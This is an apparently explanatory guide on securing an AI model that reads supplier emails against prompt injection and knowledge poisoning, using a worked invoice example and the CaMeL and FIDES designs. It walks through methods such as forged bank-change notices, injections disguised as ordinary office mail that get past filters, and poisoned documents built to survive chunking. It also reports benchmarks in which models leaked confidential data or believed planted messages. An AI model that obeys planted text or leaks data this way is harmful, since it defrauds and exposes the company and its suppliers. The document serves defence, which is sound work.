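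Web requests appear on both sides of the count. They are an outlet for data and also a source, because the page that comes back enters the model's input. If the company removed web access instead of introducing the form, it would lose one source and one action together:

| Version of the assistant | Sources | Actions the model can propose | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 4 | 4 | 16 |
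| Bank details only from the verified form | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| No web access | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Both changes | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The company should introduce the form first, even though removing web access would eliminate seven pairs and the form only four. The count treats all pairs as equal, but a forged email that redirects a month of payments does far more damage than a web page that prompts an odd reply. It helps to note the worst plausible loss for each action and who can write to each source. For this company, the bank-details action has the largest loss, and the mailbox is the easiest source to reach because anyone with the address can write to it.

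The team should count pairs of sources and actions rather than complete paths, because paths can loop. An email can prompt a web request, the returned page can prompt another, and the action may come several rounds later. An outgoing email can also re-enter the system through the sent folder. The number of possible paths has no natural limit, but each begins at one of the four sources and ends at one of the four actions.

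Risk concentrates in the model's input, which all 16 source-action pairs pass through, and in the service account, which all four actions use. Splitting that input between two separate sessions, each with two of the sources and two of the actions, would halve the number of pairs to 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. The assistant as a whole could still read every source and take every action. This only works if no text passes between the sessions, because a summary sent from one to the other would join them again.

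### Scoring a path

A count gives no idea of how hard each path is for an attacker. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, try to measure this for the healthcare assistant whose zones they had mapped in their other paper. They draw an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it underneath. Each step gets a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scheme for rating software flaws. They use the part of the scheme that measures ease of attack:

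E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Each factor is a number from a fixed list, and a higher number means an easier attack.

- AV (attack vector) is how close the attacker must get. An attack across a network has the value 0.85.
- AC (attack complexity) is 0.77 when the attack needs no special conditions and 0.44 when it does.
- PR (privileges required) is 0.85 when the attacker needs no account, 0.62 for an ordinary account and 0.27 for an administrator's.
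- UI (user interaction) is 0.85 when nobody else has to do anything and 0.62 when somebody must, for example by clicking.

The easiest possible attack scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The score falls to 2.22 if the attack requires special conditions, and to 1.62 if somebody must also click or approve something.

Two rules combine the scores of individual steps. Where the attacker has alternatives, the combined score is the maximum, since an attacker would take the easiest. Where the attacker must complete steps in sequence, it is the minimum, since the sequence is only as easy as its hardest step. Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each path into preconditions, which the attacker must achieve beforehand, and execution, the attack itself. The severity of the outcome counts only at the goal, where including it turns a score of 3.89 into a CVSS score of 7.5 out of 10.

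For prompt injection they list five alternative preconditions: a stolen user login, a compromised user's computer, a malicious authorised user, a stolen access key, and interception of the web session. The compromised computer is the easiest, at 3.89. They then recalculate the path with different sets of controls:

| Controls added | Preconditions | Execution | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
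| Main precondition hardened | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| All preconditions hardened | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Execution hardened alone | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| All preconditions hardened, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Hardening the preconditions includes stronger logins and tying sessions to known devices, while hardening execution includes normalising text and marking off retrieved content. Human approval gives no further improvement in the last row because the preconditions already hold the path at 1.62.

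That last result depends on the order in which the controls are added. If the team hardened the execution and added human approval but left the preconditions alone, the rules would give 3.89 for the preconditions and 1.62 for the execution. The path would then score 1.62, which equals the best score in the table. Nagaraja and Bahsi place approval at the highest of their four cost levels, but their arithmetic gives no reason to think it useless.

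### What the scores leave out

The scores are expert judgements rather than measurements. Nagaraja and Bahsi give each step the rating of a similar published flaw, and argue by analogy where no flaw matches. Most of their paths score exactly 7.5. They accept that this is coarse and recommend the scores for ranking and comparison, which is reasonable as long as the differences between scores exceed the disagreement between experts.

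SearchLeak suggests how large that disagreement can be. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both were rating a known flaw in a finished product. In the healthcare study, hardening the main precondition lowers the overall score from 7.5 to 6.5, a benefit no larger than the gap between these two expert ratings.

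The way Nagaraja and Bahsi connect the two halves of a path is also a problem. They set the complexity of the execution by majority vote among the preconditions, so if most ways in are complicated, they treat the attack that follows as complicated too. They count a tie as high complexity and call this "conservative". But high complexity means a hard attack and a lower score, so the cautious choice in a risk assessment would be low complexity. The vote is questionable even without a tie, because an attacker needs only one way in, and the difficulty of the others doesn't affect what happens next.

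The most serious omission is the route EchoLeak took, in which the attacker only sent an email. All five preconditions assume that the attacker is an authorised user or has captured the channel through which users send requests. Nagaraja and Bahsi include indirect injection, for instance through poisoned knowledge bases, but as a form of execution that follows one of these preconditions.

If a sixth precondition, "can send an email", is added to the list, it scores 3.89 under the method's rules because it needs no account, no special conditions and no help from anyone. Hardening the other five should then achieve nothing against an attacker who can send an email. But after the hardening, three of the six preconditions are labelled high complexity and three low. A tie counts as high, so the execution score and the path score both drop to 2.22. This is a substantial improvement on paper, although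 the email route is as open as before.

For the supplier assistant, this changes which controls come first. The company can't make the email precondition harder to meet without closing the mailbox, so stronger logins won't protect the bank details from a forged email, even if they help against other attacks. The company has to improve the execution side and limit what the assistant may do.

Because of the maximum rule, the score also doesn't reflect the changes in the previous table of pairs. Sixteen equally easy paths score the same as one, so closing four of them leaves the score at 3.89. The attack tree is still worth drawing because it makes a team state what each control makes harder and what it doesn't affect. Teams should use it alongside the count of pairs and the list of losses.

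### Why layers of checks do not simply multiply

Under the minimum rule, a second layer of defense no stronger than the first adds no protection. People who argue for a layered design usually assume the opposite, that each layer cuts the remaining risk by its own success rate.

Suppose the company puts three checks between an incoming email and the supplier records: a filter on the mailbox, an instruction to the model to ignore commands in emails, and a second model that reviews each proposed change. In tests, each check misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one check is no more likely to get past the next, all three checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of attacks, or one hostile email in 1,000.

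But all three checks read the same email, so one kind of text, perhaps an instruction written as routine business correspondence, could get past all of them. If 5% of attacks are of that kind, at least 50 malicious emails in 1,000 get through. Each check still misses only 10%, so the company couldn't detect the problem from the separate test results. Those results show only that the combined miss rate is between zero and 10%, because any attack that passes all three checks must also pass each one. Measuring the actual rate requires testing the three checks together.

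If the miss rates are multiplied, a fourth check of the same kind should cut the share of false changes that get through to 0.01%. But if the same text defeats that check too, the true figure stays at 5% or more. The wording of an email has no effect on a phone call to a contact already on file. If the caller misses 10% of false changes for unrelated reasons, such as haste, about 0.5% get through.

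In EchoLeak, the classifier and the model failed for a similar reason, because text that resembled ordinary correspondence got past the classifier and directed the model. The link filter and the browser rule had unrelated weaknesses, but both failed on the same message, largely because the researchers had looked for a way around each obstacle before going on to the next. The ReLeak team used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, which makes such a search easier.

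A miss rate measured on a fixed set of test emails therefore describes only attackers who don't adapt to the checks. Willison considers even a 95% catch rate "a failing grade" by the standards of web security. When a team adds a check, it should ask what would make it fail at the same time as the existing ones. The three checks above are weak in this respect because the same email can defeat them all.

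### How often planted instructions occur

Everything so far concerns what an attacker could do. The best public evidence on the likelihood of attacks through web pages is a search for planted instructions that Google published in April 2026. Its staff searched Common Crawl, an archive that copies between two and three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They then had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match and checked the remaining cases by hand.

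Most of the initial hits were harmless because they came from articles quoting examples of prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI-written answers, or requests for AI systems to stay away. A few were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make the reader's computer delete its files. The researchers found little sophistication and no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence in the same week.

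Google didn't report how many malicious pages there were or what share of all pages they made up, so the 32% is growth from an unknown starting point. At that rate, the number would roughly triple in a year, but two readings three months apart are a weak basis for a forecast. The study also counts attempts without measuring how many would have worked.

The bigger limitation for the supplier assistant is that Google searched Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media and contains no private email. The study therefore covers only one of the assistant's four sources, and it isn't the one strangers can reach most easily. Text like EchoLeak's, which read as a message to a person and never mentioned an AI, might also contain none of the phrases Google searched for. Such a search finds careless attackers more easily than careful ones, so the low sophistication of the attacks it found may partly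 reflect the method. Google acknowledges that it might miss uncommon patterns.

Still, the study is a useful corrective to the disclosures of EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, which show that skilled researchers can build such attacks against a major product but have no known victims. For web pages, the evidence is consistent with a growing threat in which mischief is common and competent crime is rare. It doesn't support a numerical probability of attack for any one company.

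Even without an estimate of how often attacks succeed, the company can decide whether to adopt a control by working out how often one would have to succeed for the control to pay for itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a diverted payment costs £80,000 and the verified form costs £4,000 a year in staff time. The form breaks even if it prevents one diverted payment in 20 years. At 400 emails a day and 250 working days a year, the assistant handles two million emails in that time, so the form is worth having if even one of them would otherwise divert a payment.

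No study of public web pages could rule out a rate that low. The email also wouldn't need to contain an injection. Fraudsters already send human clerks plain notices that a supplier has changed banks, and a model that treated one as genuine would make the same change. The company should therefore introduce the form without waiting for an estimate of how often prompt injection occurs.

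## Deciding which documents the system may read and believe

When a company receives a notice that a supplier has changed banks, it has to decide whether the assistant may read the notice and how far the assistant should believe it. These decisions are easy to confuse, but permissions settle only the first, because a forged notice can be in a folder that everyone concerned is allowed to open.

### Whose permissions govern a search

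A search can use the permissions of the employee who asked, of the program that built the index, or of the assistant itself. The indexing program usually has the widest access, because it must open every document. If searches use its permissions, anyone who can ask a question can receive text from any indexed file, and the retriever becomes a confused deputy. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare this to a familiar fault in websites, where a visitor changes the record number in a web address and sees somebody else's record.

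When an employee asks a question, the assistant should search with her permissions, so that it retrieves only what she could open herself. EchoLeak succeeded despite this rule because the hostile email was in the employee's own mailbox.

The supplier assistant has no such employee, because incoming emails start its work. As first built, it searches with its own service account, which can read the contract notes on every supplier, so a reply to one supplier can quote another's prices. The company could tell the model to keep prices confidential, but confidentiality would then depend on the model following that instruction. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave 19 current models office tasks in a simulated company, built with a commercial product, where the agent could read every system. In 249 of 2,304 answered runs, the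 model tried to send sensitive data to the wrong audience, such as a confidential risk score to the customer it described. Eighteen of the 19 models did this at least once. Each task contained something meant to invite a mistake, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

A safer rule is to search only the notes filed under the supplier who will receive the reply. This extends the privilege rule that David C cites to reading, where it has far fewer drawbacks than it does for actions. A forger writing in a supplier's name would still trigger a search of that supplier's notes, so the reply has to go to the address on file. Purchasing staff who want to compare two suppliers can ask the assistant themselves, under their own permissions.

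### Filtering before the search or after it

A system can filter documents before the search if the indexing program copies each document's list of permitted readers onto every passage, so that the retriever considers only the passages the current reader may see. It can also filter afterwards, in which case the retriever searches everything and other software removes any passages the reader may not see.

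Filtering by permission after retrieval is easy to build but wasteful. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee may see 2% of the passages in an index and the retriever returns the ten nearest to her question. If her permissions are unrelated to the subject of her question, there is a 0.98¹⁰ chance, about 82%, that the filter removes all ten. To leave her with ten, the retriever would have to fetch about 500. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) also describes how this approach spends most of the search effort on passages the user isn't allowed to see, and misses relevant ones unless the system fetches extra.

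The security objection is more serious. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after retrieval as insufficient on its own, because the forbidden passage has already left the store and only one piece of software keeps it from reaching the model.

Separate indexes for separate groups avoid this problem, since a search can't return what its index doesn't contain, but if eight groups share a passage, the company stores it eight times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines all these methods in its example of a claims officer who may see claim 4471 but not claim 4472. The system filters before the search, checks again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate index. This combination is a sensible default for most companies.

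Some researchers have tried letting a model decide who may see what. *ARBITER* (2025) reached 85% accuracy on invented roles, which its developers concede is too low for deployment. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, reports that confidentiality filters' recall fell to 74.35% when users left the project's name out of their questions, so the filters missed about a quarter of what they should have caught. Ordinary software can look up permissions, so there is little reason to have a model guess them.

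### Stale permissions and overshared files

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) notes that both filters and separate indexes need authorisation data at the moment of retrieval. That data is often a copy, which can go out of date. Suppose an employee leaves the purchasing team on a Monday and the index refreshes its permissions every Sunday. She immediately loses access to purchasing's files on the file share, but the assistant keeps answering her questions from those files for six more days.

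More frequent refreshes take a lot of work because, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a policy change affects every passage. If purchasing's folder held 2,000 documents of 25 passages each, closing it to one person would mean rewriting 50,000 labels. Labels that name a group instead of its members help, because the retriever can look up the group's membership during the search. They don't help when the folder passes to another group, or when someone deletes a document and its passages stay in the index.

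The check after the search can close this gap. It covers only about ten passages, so it can look up the user's current permissions for those documents directly on the file share. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, describes newer designs that verify permissions again before the text reaches the model.

Neither check helps with a file whose permissions are up to date but far too broad. A company may have a salary spreadsheet in a folder that all staff can open, which does little harm while nobody knows where to look. Searching by subject means that nobody has to know. An employee who asks how the company sets pay may receive a passage from a spreadsheet they didn't know existed. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing company AI systems, warns that similarity search may bring up sensitive material that ordinary application permissions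 kept out of sight.

The team should therefore clean up file permissions before connecting the assistant. It should list the files that everyone can open, connect only the folders the assistant needs, and try searches for words like "salary" and "password" from an ordinary employee's account. It should also log every search. The minimum record in *AGL-1* contains the query, the identity of the user or agent, the decision and the reason for it, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. An investigator who finds an overshared file can use these records to work out who has already received text from it.

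### What an author has authority over

A document's author has authority over its contents but not over the task for which the assistant reads it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*: permission to publish content about a product doesn't imply authority to direct the customer's agent.

Their experiment shows how much can depend on the distinction. A seller could write only the text attached to its own product, and couldn't change the product's public facts or see anything about the buyer. The planted text contained instructions for the assistant, which ran on GPT-5, to keep the product in focus, connect it to the information it had about the buyer's needs, and offer help with the next steps. Buyers chose the product more often than they did with neutral text, by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Language models played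 the buyers, so the effect on people is unknown. The attack altered no facts about any product, so checking those facts would not have detected it.

Authority over content has limits too. A supplier can state its own prices, but not what the company has agreed to pay. In one of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, a customer claims in a comment on a support ticket that the company has approved a 20% credit, but the staff's record shows that the customer isn't eligible. The correct answer follows the staff record, because only staff can grant a credit. In a matching task, staff did approve the credit, so a model can't score well by denying every credit.

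Models often fail to rank sources this way unaided. In another task, the user asked for the status of a support ticket and told the agent to check two chat channels first. The ticket system listed the ticket as solved, but planted chat messages claimed that somebody had reopened it. In 47 of 57 runs, the model reported it as open. Claude Sonnet 5.5 noted the disagreement in one run and still went with the chat. Claude Opus 5.5 never went with the chat, and in one run it pointed out that the ticket's history showed no reopening. This is only one task, the user had told the agents to check the chat, and colleagues sometimes learn things before the ticket system is updated. The result is still a good reason to write down which system is authoritative for which fact. The instructions shared by most of the tasks contained no such ranking.

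### False facts with no instruction in them

The planted chat messages are a case of knowledge poisoning, which *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines as inserting malicious content before the system retrieves it. The content may include instructions but doesn't have to. One of the four poisoning methods in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) only replaces names and numbers in existing documents, which is enough to create a false bank notice.

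The best-known early attack, PoisonedRAG, built each text from two parts. One repeated the expected question so that the retriever would pick the text, and the other supported the wrong answer. According to *TRIS* (2026), five such texts per question were enough for a success rate above 90%.

Later work suggests that this figure depended on easy conditions. Splitting a document into passages can separate the two pieces. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survived in its best passage. With the smallest passages they tried, PoisonedRAG's documents kept a median of 32%. A passage needed about 70% to get through reranking, a second sorting that compares each result more closely with the question. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that slightly rephrasing the question could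 halve an attack's effectiveness.

Planted documents also have to compete with correct ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on five standard sets of questions, then on enlarged versions whose stores held more texts with the right answer. These are the shares of questions on which three of the attacks produced the attacker's answer, for two of the sets:

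| Attack | Natural Questions | Enlarged | HotpotQA | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (no access to the retriever) | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 100% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |

Extra correct texts defeat most of the attacks in the table, but CorruptRAG-AK still works about half the time. Zhang and colleagues say in their summary that CorruptRAG-AS also holds up, but the figures for these two sets don't support that. Attackers can also adapt to the splitting. Nie and colleagues later built an attack that kept a median of 81% of its similarity in the smallest passages, and Hu and colleagues trained a model to write poison that survives both splitting and rewording. They warn that testing a system with the older attacks may give a team a false sense of security.

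The enlarged stores offer little reassurance to the supplier company if it has only one or two notes on most suppliers, because few genuine notes would compete with a false one. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which planted misleading write-ups for AI security agents to find, reports that agents are especially vulnerable where evidence is sparse. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) tested a near-extreme case by publishing false pages about invented people, where few genuine pages could compete. Accuracy on questions about these people fell by 95% in ChatGPT and 65% in Perplexity.

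Correct documents are also less effective against a false notice of change than against other false facts. Thirty old invoices with the right account number don't contradict a notice that the number has since changed. Extra correct copies protect facts that stay the same, but bank details occasionally change.

Poisoning can also be hard to notice. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), the attacker adds one document in natural prose, with the target question as its title and no commands in the text. The retriever didn't return this document for any of 100 unrelated questions, so a team that spot-checks general answer quality would probably miss the poisoning.

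### Filters that look for instructions

A common defence against hostile documents is a filter, usually a smaller model trained to spot planted instructions. The most thorough test of such filters is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences: four filters, three ways of wording the prompt, three ways of training the model, and two schemes that rely on a test unknown to the attacker. Ten of the 12 mainly guard against prompt injection, and the other two against users who want harmful answers.

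The attackers adapted to each defence. In the automatic attacks, a program generated a text, tested it on the defended system, and used the response to improve the text over many rounds. For several defences, a language model rewrote the text. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Most of the defences let through over 90% of the adapted attacks. Among the filters, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each let through over 90%, and PIGuard let through 71%. The researchers compared automatic and human attacks on a subset of scenarios. The automatic search succeeded in 69% of them, and the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

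Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in the tests originally reported. The gap between those rates and the later ones comes from how the defences were tested. Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the input, let through as few as 1% of the attacks supplied with AgentDojo, a common test suite, but more than 95% once the search for attacks had adapted to it. The supplied attacks are fixed and public, and developers had trained three of the four filters on collections of known attacks. A good score on such a test mostly shows that a filter can recognise text similar to its training examples.

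An attacker who knows about the filter will word the attack differently. One text that got past Protect AI's filter was disguised as an office rule requiring staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain tracking file. Like the EchoLeak email, it reads as ordinary correspondence, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of genuine office mail.

The conditions favoured the attackers. The search program received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, and the contestants could watch the agent work. Someone who emails the supplier assistant can't see the score or the agent's work, although a determined forger could obtain a commercial filter and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic, so the AgentDojo results don't cover payments directly.

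Supporters of filters can accept all of this and still want one, because few attackers will spend days refining a text, and the planted instructions Google found on public web pages were mostly crude. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar includes filters in the first of three lines of defence, but he advises teams to concentrate on limiting the damage after that line fails.

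A filter can also alert staff to hostile documents. Suppose that 10 of the supplier assistant's 100,000 emails a year are hostile, and that the filter flags nine of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 1,009 alarms a year, of which only nine would be real. That is about four alarms each working day, few enough for somebody in IT to read. A real alarm may help them find hostile emails from the same sender that the filter missed. The company should therefore run a filter, but it shouldn't believe a document just because the filter passed it.

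### Labels that record who wrote a passage

Text alone is poor evidence of who wrote it, so the system has to record provenance at ingestion, when a document enters the store. For the supplier assistant, each passage should have labels recording its author (or "unknown"), who saved it, how it arrived, the date, the supplier it concerns, and who, if anyone, has verified it. Ordinary software should set these labels from facts such as the login or the mailbox, never from claims in the document itself.

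The company can go further and keep outsiders' text and its own staff's text in separate indexes. A search of the staff index for the company's payment policy then can't return a supplier's words, however closely an attacker has matched them to the question. Labels in a shared index protect less well because they have to be right on every passage. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports defences that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were randomly wrong. Separate indexes require an extra search whenever a task needs both kinds of text, and somebody has to decide where mixed documents go. The contract notes are mixed, so they belong with the outside text unless purchasing starts separating quotations from its own notes.

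Only the ingestion program should be able to add passages to the index, because none of this works if anyone can write to it directly. McKerchar also advises teams to log every write to an agent's memory as a security event. *SMSR* (2026) describes a store in which each genuine entry has a cryptographic tag, a code that only the approved software can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the entry. Its tests include false company policies written straight into the database, which have no tag. False policies that a legitimate user adds in the normal way do get valid tags, so a tag is good evidence of how an entry arrived but can't show that the entry is true.

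The system also has to keep labels attached when it processes the text. When it splits a document, it can copy the document's labels to every passage. Labeling a summary is harder because a summary mixes sources. A cautious system gives the summary the least trusted author label among its sources and shows it only to people who may read all of them. If Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Chloe the other, only Ben may read the summary.

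*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes what can happen without such a rule. A document from an outsider claims, in three different wordings, that returning users can skip the second login step. Because the claim is repeated, the agent keeps it when summarizing the document, then saves it to permanent memory as one of the system's own notes.

Text copied by hand loses the record of where it came from, as when purchasing staff paste suppliers' paragraphs into the contract notes. The ingestion program can compare new notes with stored emails and mark the passages that match, but it would miss a paragraph that an employee had reworded.

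Under strict inheritance, nearly everything the supplier assistant writes soon carries the outside label, because nearly all of it draws on some supplier's email. The label then stops being informative, so the company needs a way to raise the trust level of a single fact. A named person checks the fact against an independent source and enters it as a new record under her own name, which is how the verified form handles bank details. Even an accurate label has no effect until software acts on it, either while the assistant plans or when it calls a tool.

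### A false notice among the contract notes

Suppose a forger emails the purchasing department, posing as a supplier called Harbour Timber. The email says the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number and a new phone number for queries. An employee pastes the email into Harbour Timber's contract note. The instruction filter passes the note because it contains no instruction. The permission checks pass it because the assistant may read that supplier's notes, and the file share lists a trusted employee as the last person to save it.

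With the verified form in place, the assistant can no longer propose new bank details, but the notice can still do damage if the forger also fills in the form. Someone in accounts then has to confirm the change through a contact already on file, and she may ask the assistant for Harbour Timber's phone number. If the assistant takes the number from the contract note, she will call the forger.

The author label can catch this because it marks the note as outside text that nobody has verified. The assistant may then report the phone number as a claim, with its source and date, but not as the number on file. But the label fails if the employee reworded the notice and saved it in a note marked as the company's own.

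A more reliable rule restricts the facts themselves, so that account numbers and contact details come only from the supplier record, no matter who wrote the retrieved text. Software can enforce this by filling in those fields from the record, so the model never copies them from a retrieved passage. The company then has to guard the phone numbers in the supplier record as strictly as the account numbers, or a forger will change the phone number first.

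Genuine suppliers sometimes change banks, so the assistant shouldn't discard the notice. It can send the form to the address on file, and a genuine supplier will fill it in.

This rule works only when there is a record that settles the matter, and the invented company has none for payment terms. If a false note gives Harbour Timber's new payment term as 7 days instead of 30, the only other evidence in the store may be an older note. The author label is then the assistant's only warning, and someone has to check the signed contract.

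## Keeping retrieved text from steering the plan

The supplier assistant has to act on an invoice even after correctly labelling it as an outsider's text, because the amount to pay comes from the supplier. The orchestrator therefore has to use the facts in the invoice without letting the invoice's text determine the next action. An ordinary agent loop can't do this, because the invoice and the instructions go into the same input.

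Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to restructure the agent loop. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably meet this standard with current language models, so each design gives up some tasks in return for security.

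### From a fixed workflow to labelled values

The strictest design is a fixed workflow. Developers write a list of possible actions, the model only picks from the list, and nothing that an action returns goes back to the model. A customer-service chatbot of this kind might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. The supplier assistant could sort each email as an invoice, a payment question, a change of bank or something else, then run the steps developers wrote for that category. The model has to read the email to sort it, so a sender can in effect choose any action on the list. That is acceptable if the list contains only actions the company would let any sender trigger, such as sending the verified form to the address on file.

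Having the model plan before it reads any document gives it more freedom. The model sees the request and the tool descriptions and lists the calls it needs, and the orchestrator runs that list whatever the documents contain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants today's schedule sent to his boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

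A separate "quarantined" model with no tools can read the untrusted text and answer questions about it, while a "privileged" model, which has the tools, never sees that text. In a simple version, a quarantined model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a hostile file can at most be wrongly counted as one. Willison proposed a fuller version in 2023, in which the orchestrator stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$VAR`. The privileged model can pass the name to a tool, and the orchestrator fills in the contents when the tool runs.

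The most flexible design also labels every stored value with its source, so that software can refuse a call that would put an outsider's value in the wrong place. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, do this. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies both as forms of Willison's two-model arrangement.

(The remaining pattern deletes the user's own words before the model writes its reply. It guards against a malicious user rather than a malicious document.)

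### CaMeL writes the plan as a program

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For an invoice from Harbour Timber, it would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model receives the company's standing instruction and the tool descriptions. Without having seen the email, it writes a short program:

```
mail    = read_email(message_id)
invoice = quarantined_model("find number and amount", mail.body)
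queue_payment(supplier_on_file(mail.sender), invoice.amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and records that its contents came from outside.

3. The quarantined model reads the body and returns the invoice number and the amount. The interpreter carries the record forward, so the amount also counts as coming from outside.

4. Before the last line, the interpreter compares the origins of the supplier and the amount with the company's policy for payments, and either makes the call or refuses it.

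The email might also contain a hidden instruction to send the contract notes to an outside address. That instruction may well mislead the quarantined model, but the model has no tool for sending anything, and the program has no line that sends the notes.

The drawback of this protection is that the privileged model must write code for data it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that developers had to add the exact format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions, as CaMeL's original evaluation had also required. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems right for a payment queue with fixed fields, but knowing an email's format helps less when its content determines what should happen next. If Harbour Timber disputes two old payments and asks for a phone call, the program can handle that only if the model wrote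 code for it in advance.

### FIDES puts a label on every value

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the planning model choose one tool call at a time. The model can therefore react to what it learns, within limits that the labels set.

Each value has two labels. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have influenced the value and "trusted" otherwise. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the value. When the system combines values, the result gets the lowest integrity label among its sources, and only people who may read all the sources may read it.

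The planner's input as a whole also has labels. If one untrusted email enters it, everything the planner proposes afterwards counts as untrusted, and a strict policy would refuse every consequential action. FIDES avoids this by keeping the email out of the planner's input.

Suppose Harbour Timber sends an invoice for £6,400 and asks when the company will pay. The email has the same hidden instruction as before.

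1. The planner's input starts with the standing instruction from the head of accounts, which is trusted.

2. The planner calls the tool that reads the email. Software around the tool labels the subject and body as untrusted and readable by accounts staff and Harbour Timber. It labels the arrival time as trusted, because the company's own mail server set it.

3. The body would lower the integrity of the planner's input, so FIDES stores it as `email_1.body` and shows the planner only that name. The planner can still see the arrival time.

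4. The planner has the quarantined model classify the email as "invoice", "question", "both" or "other". Software restricts the output to these four words. The answer, "both", is untrusted, but its label also records that it came from a short list.

5. The planner looks at the answer. Strictly, this makes its input untrusted. The company's policy can make an exception, because one of four fixed words can't carry an instruction.

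6. The quarantined model extracts the amount, and FIDES stores it as an untrusted value.

7. The planner proposes a payment, with the supplier's identity taken from the supplier record and the amount given by name. A policy engine, which is an enforcement point, confirms that the choice of call and the supplier are trusted. The company's policy lets the amount come from outside, so the payment goes into the queue.

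8. The planner proposes a reply to the address on file. If the draft quotes a contract note that only accounts and purchasing may read, the policy engine refuses to send it, because Harbour Timber isn't among the note's readers.

The planner never sees the hidden instruction, and the quarantined model, which does see it, can't send anything.

The exception in step 5 needs care. Costa and colleagues rank types of value by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice among four words carries two, and free text has no limit. This ranking helps show whether an attacker can smuggle in a sentence, but it is a poor measure of the possible damage. If "change of bank" were on the list and led straight to a new account number, a forger could change the account with a two-bit value.

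FIDES also leaves some leaks open by design, because it controls where a value goes but not what an outsider can infer from the system's actions. If the assistant emailed only suppliers whose contracts the company meant to end, receiving an email would reveal the decision, whatever its text. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking such inferences would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

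### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

The usual test for these designs is *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases set in a simulated office suite, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's instruction in data that a tool returns. Separate checks establish whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal, because an agent that did nothing would pass every security check.

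Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on GPT-4o with an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. The second column below shows the number of successful attacks in all four settings, and the others show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
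| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| All tool results hidden, no checks | 0 | 48 | 43 | 57 | 38 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 64 | 50 | 65 | 64 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

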